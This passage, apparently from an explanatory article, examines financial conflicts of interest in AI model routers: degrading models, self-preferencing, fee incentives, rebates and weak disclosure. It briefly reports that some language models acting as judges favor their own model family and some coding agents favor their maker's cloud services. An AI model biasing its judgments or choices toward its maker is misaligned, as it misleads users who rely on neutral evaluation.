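1 + 0.7 × P cents.

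With P at 1 cent, this comes to 1.7 cents, about half of what the company paid before. Previously, the user eventually got every task solved, and now gets 30% of them solved.

Whether slowing the model is profitable depends on how often an abandoned task leads to a cancellation. Suppose each cancellation costs the company $50 in future profit. If one abandoned task in 1,000 leads to a cancellation, P is 5 cents and slowing the model loses money. If one in 5,000 does, P is 1 cent and slowing the model makes money. People on free plans are probably more likely to get a slowed model, because the company loses less when they leave.

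The paper's model assumes that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, but a task that has already failed twice is probably hard. It also assumes that users always make a first attempt, but real users who expect a slow and mediocre answer may stop asking, which would make slowing the AI models less attractive. The paper contains no data on real companies, and there seems to be no public evidence that any AI company has slowed its models for this reason.

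One remedy the paper mentions is to let users pick the model themselves, as OpenAI's menu does. This helps those who know which model they need. Everyone else gets the default. Before GPT-5, for example, only a tiny share of free users chose reasoning models.

The company has a different conflict of interest when customers pay by the token. With the standard model in the example, customers pay for an average of 3.3 attempts per solved task, so the company earns more from a model that often fails, as long as they keep trying and don't go elsewhere.

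### Routers whose owners also sell models

Self-preference of the kind in the Google Shopping case requires a router that chooses between its owner's models and competitors' models. Such routers are becoming more common. Goldman reports that in August 2026 Meta and the coding-tool company Cursor were working on routers and the video company Runway had launched one. All three also develop models. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, can automatically choose among models from OpenAI and its competitors. Cloudflare offers a router and also runs open-weight models on its own servers.

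An owner's preference for its own model isn't always bad for the customer. Suppose a company charges $1 per task for its own model, which costs 40 cents to run, and a rival charges 80 cents for an equally good model. A customer who pays for each task would want the rival's model, but the company earns 60 cents by choosing its own. If the customer instead pays a flat monthly fee, the company saves 40 cents per task by choosing its own model, and the customer pays nothing extra. The customer then loses out only if the company's model is slower or worse.

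There seems to be no documented case of a commercial router favoring its owner's models over better or cheaper ones from competitors. The closest evidence is that some language models used as judges favor answers from their own model family, and some coding agents favor their maker's cloud services.

This lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, because the small bonus for friendly companies that Brin and Page described would be very hard to detect. Suppose two models cost the same and succeed on 80% and 81% of tasks, and the router's owner secretly adds two points to the weaker one's score. The router then sends all its traffic to the weaker model, and users lose 10 solved tasks per 1,000. An outsider would have to send about 25,000 tasks to each model for an 80% chance of detecting any difference between them. Even then, the owner could call the router's choice an honest mistake.

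A pattern of mistakes would be more revealing than a single one. If a router doesn't favor its owner's models, its mistakes in close decisions should hurt those models about as often as they help them. Checking this takes many decisions and a reliable measure of which model was better. For the Google Shopping case, the Commission analyzed about 1.7 billion search queries and obtained Google's internal documents. Nobody outside a router company has comparable data on its router's decisions.

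### How independent routers earn money

A router company with no models of its own can still have a financial interest in which model it chooses. In 2025 OpenRouter did not mark up the prices of models but took a 5.5% fee when customers bought credit. At that rate, a router company earns 11 cents on a $2 request and 5.5 cents on a $1 request. It therefore earns more in the short run by choosing expensive models, although customers who came to save money may leave if it does.

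A fixed fee per request would remove this incentive. If the router company instead took a share of the customer's savings, the incentive would reverse, because the company would earn most by choosing the cheapest model that customers tolerate. It would also have a reason to exaggerate what the customer would have spent without the router, since its share would depend on that figure.

Rebates from developers would be a greater concern. If a developer secretly returned 20 cents of every dollar to a router that charges 5.5%, the router would earn 25.5 cents per dollar spent on that developer's model and 5.5 cents per dollar on an equally expensive competitor's. The rebate would amount to paid placement, whatever its name in the contract. The FTC's letters were about search engines, but they interpret a general ban on deceptive business practices. A router that claimed to choose only on merit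 while taking such rebates might therefore break US law, though no case seems to have tested this.

An investor can also have a stake in both the selector and a company whose models it selects, as Menlo Ventures does with OpenRouter and Anthropic. OpenRouter's Chris Clark described the business to Goldman as "a deep partnership" with the companies that supply models, and that relationship may make OpenRouter reluctant to lower an important supplier's ranking.

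### What routers disclose

Routers are better at disclosing which model they chose than why they chose it. OpenRouter's responses name the model and host used, and GitHub Copilot can show which model its automatic setting used. In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was moving some emotionally sensitive conversations to a different model. OpenAI then explained that it switched models message by message and that ChatGPT would say which one was active if asked, but users who didn't suspect a switch had no reason to ask.

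When a router names the model it chose, the customer can check the bill and try the same request elsewhere, but can't tell whether the choice involved a rebate, an ownership stake or a bonus in the score. No major router seems to publish how often it picks models in which its owner has a financial interest, or how those models perform compared with the ones it passed over.

Software may also ignore what a router does disclose. An agent that makes 300 calls overnight receives a model's name in each response, but usually nobody reads them. The person who chose the router, perhaps months earlier, is the one who needs to know about its interests.
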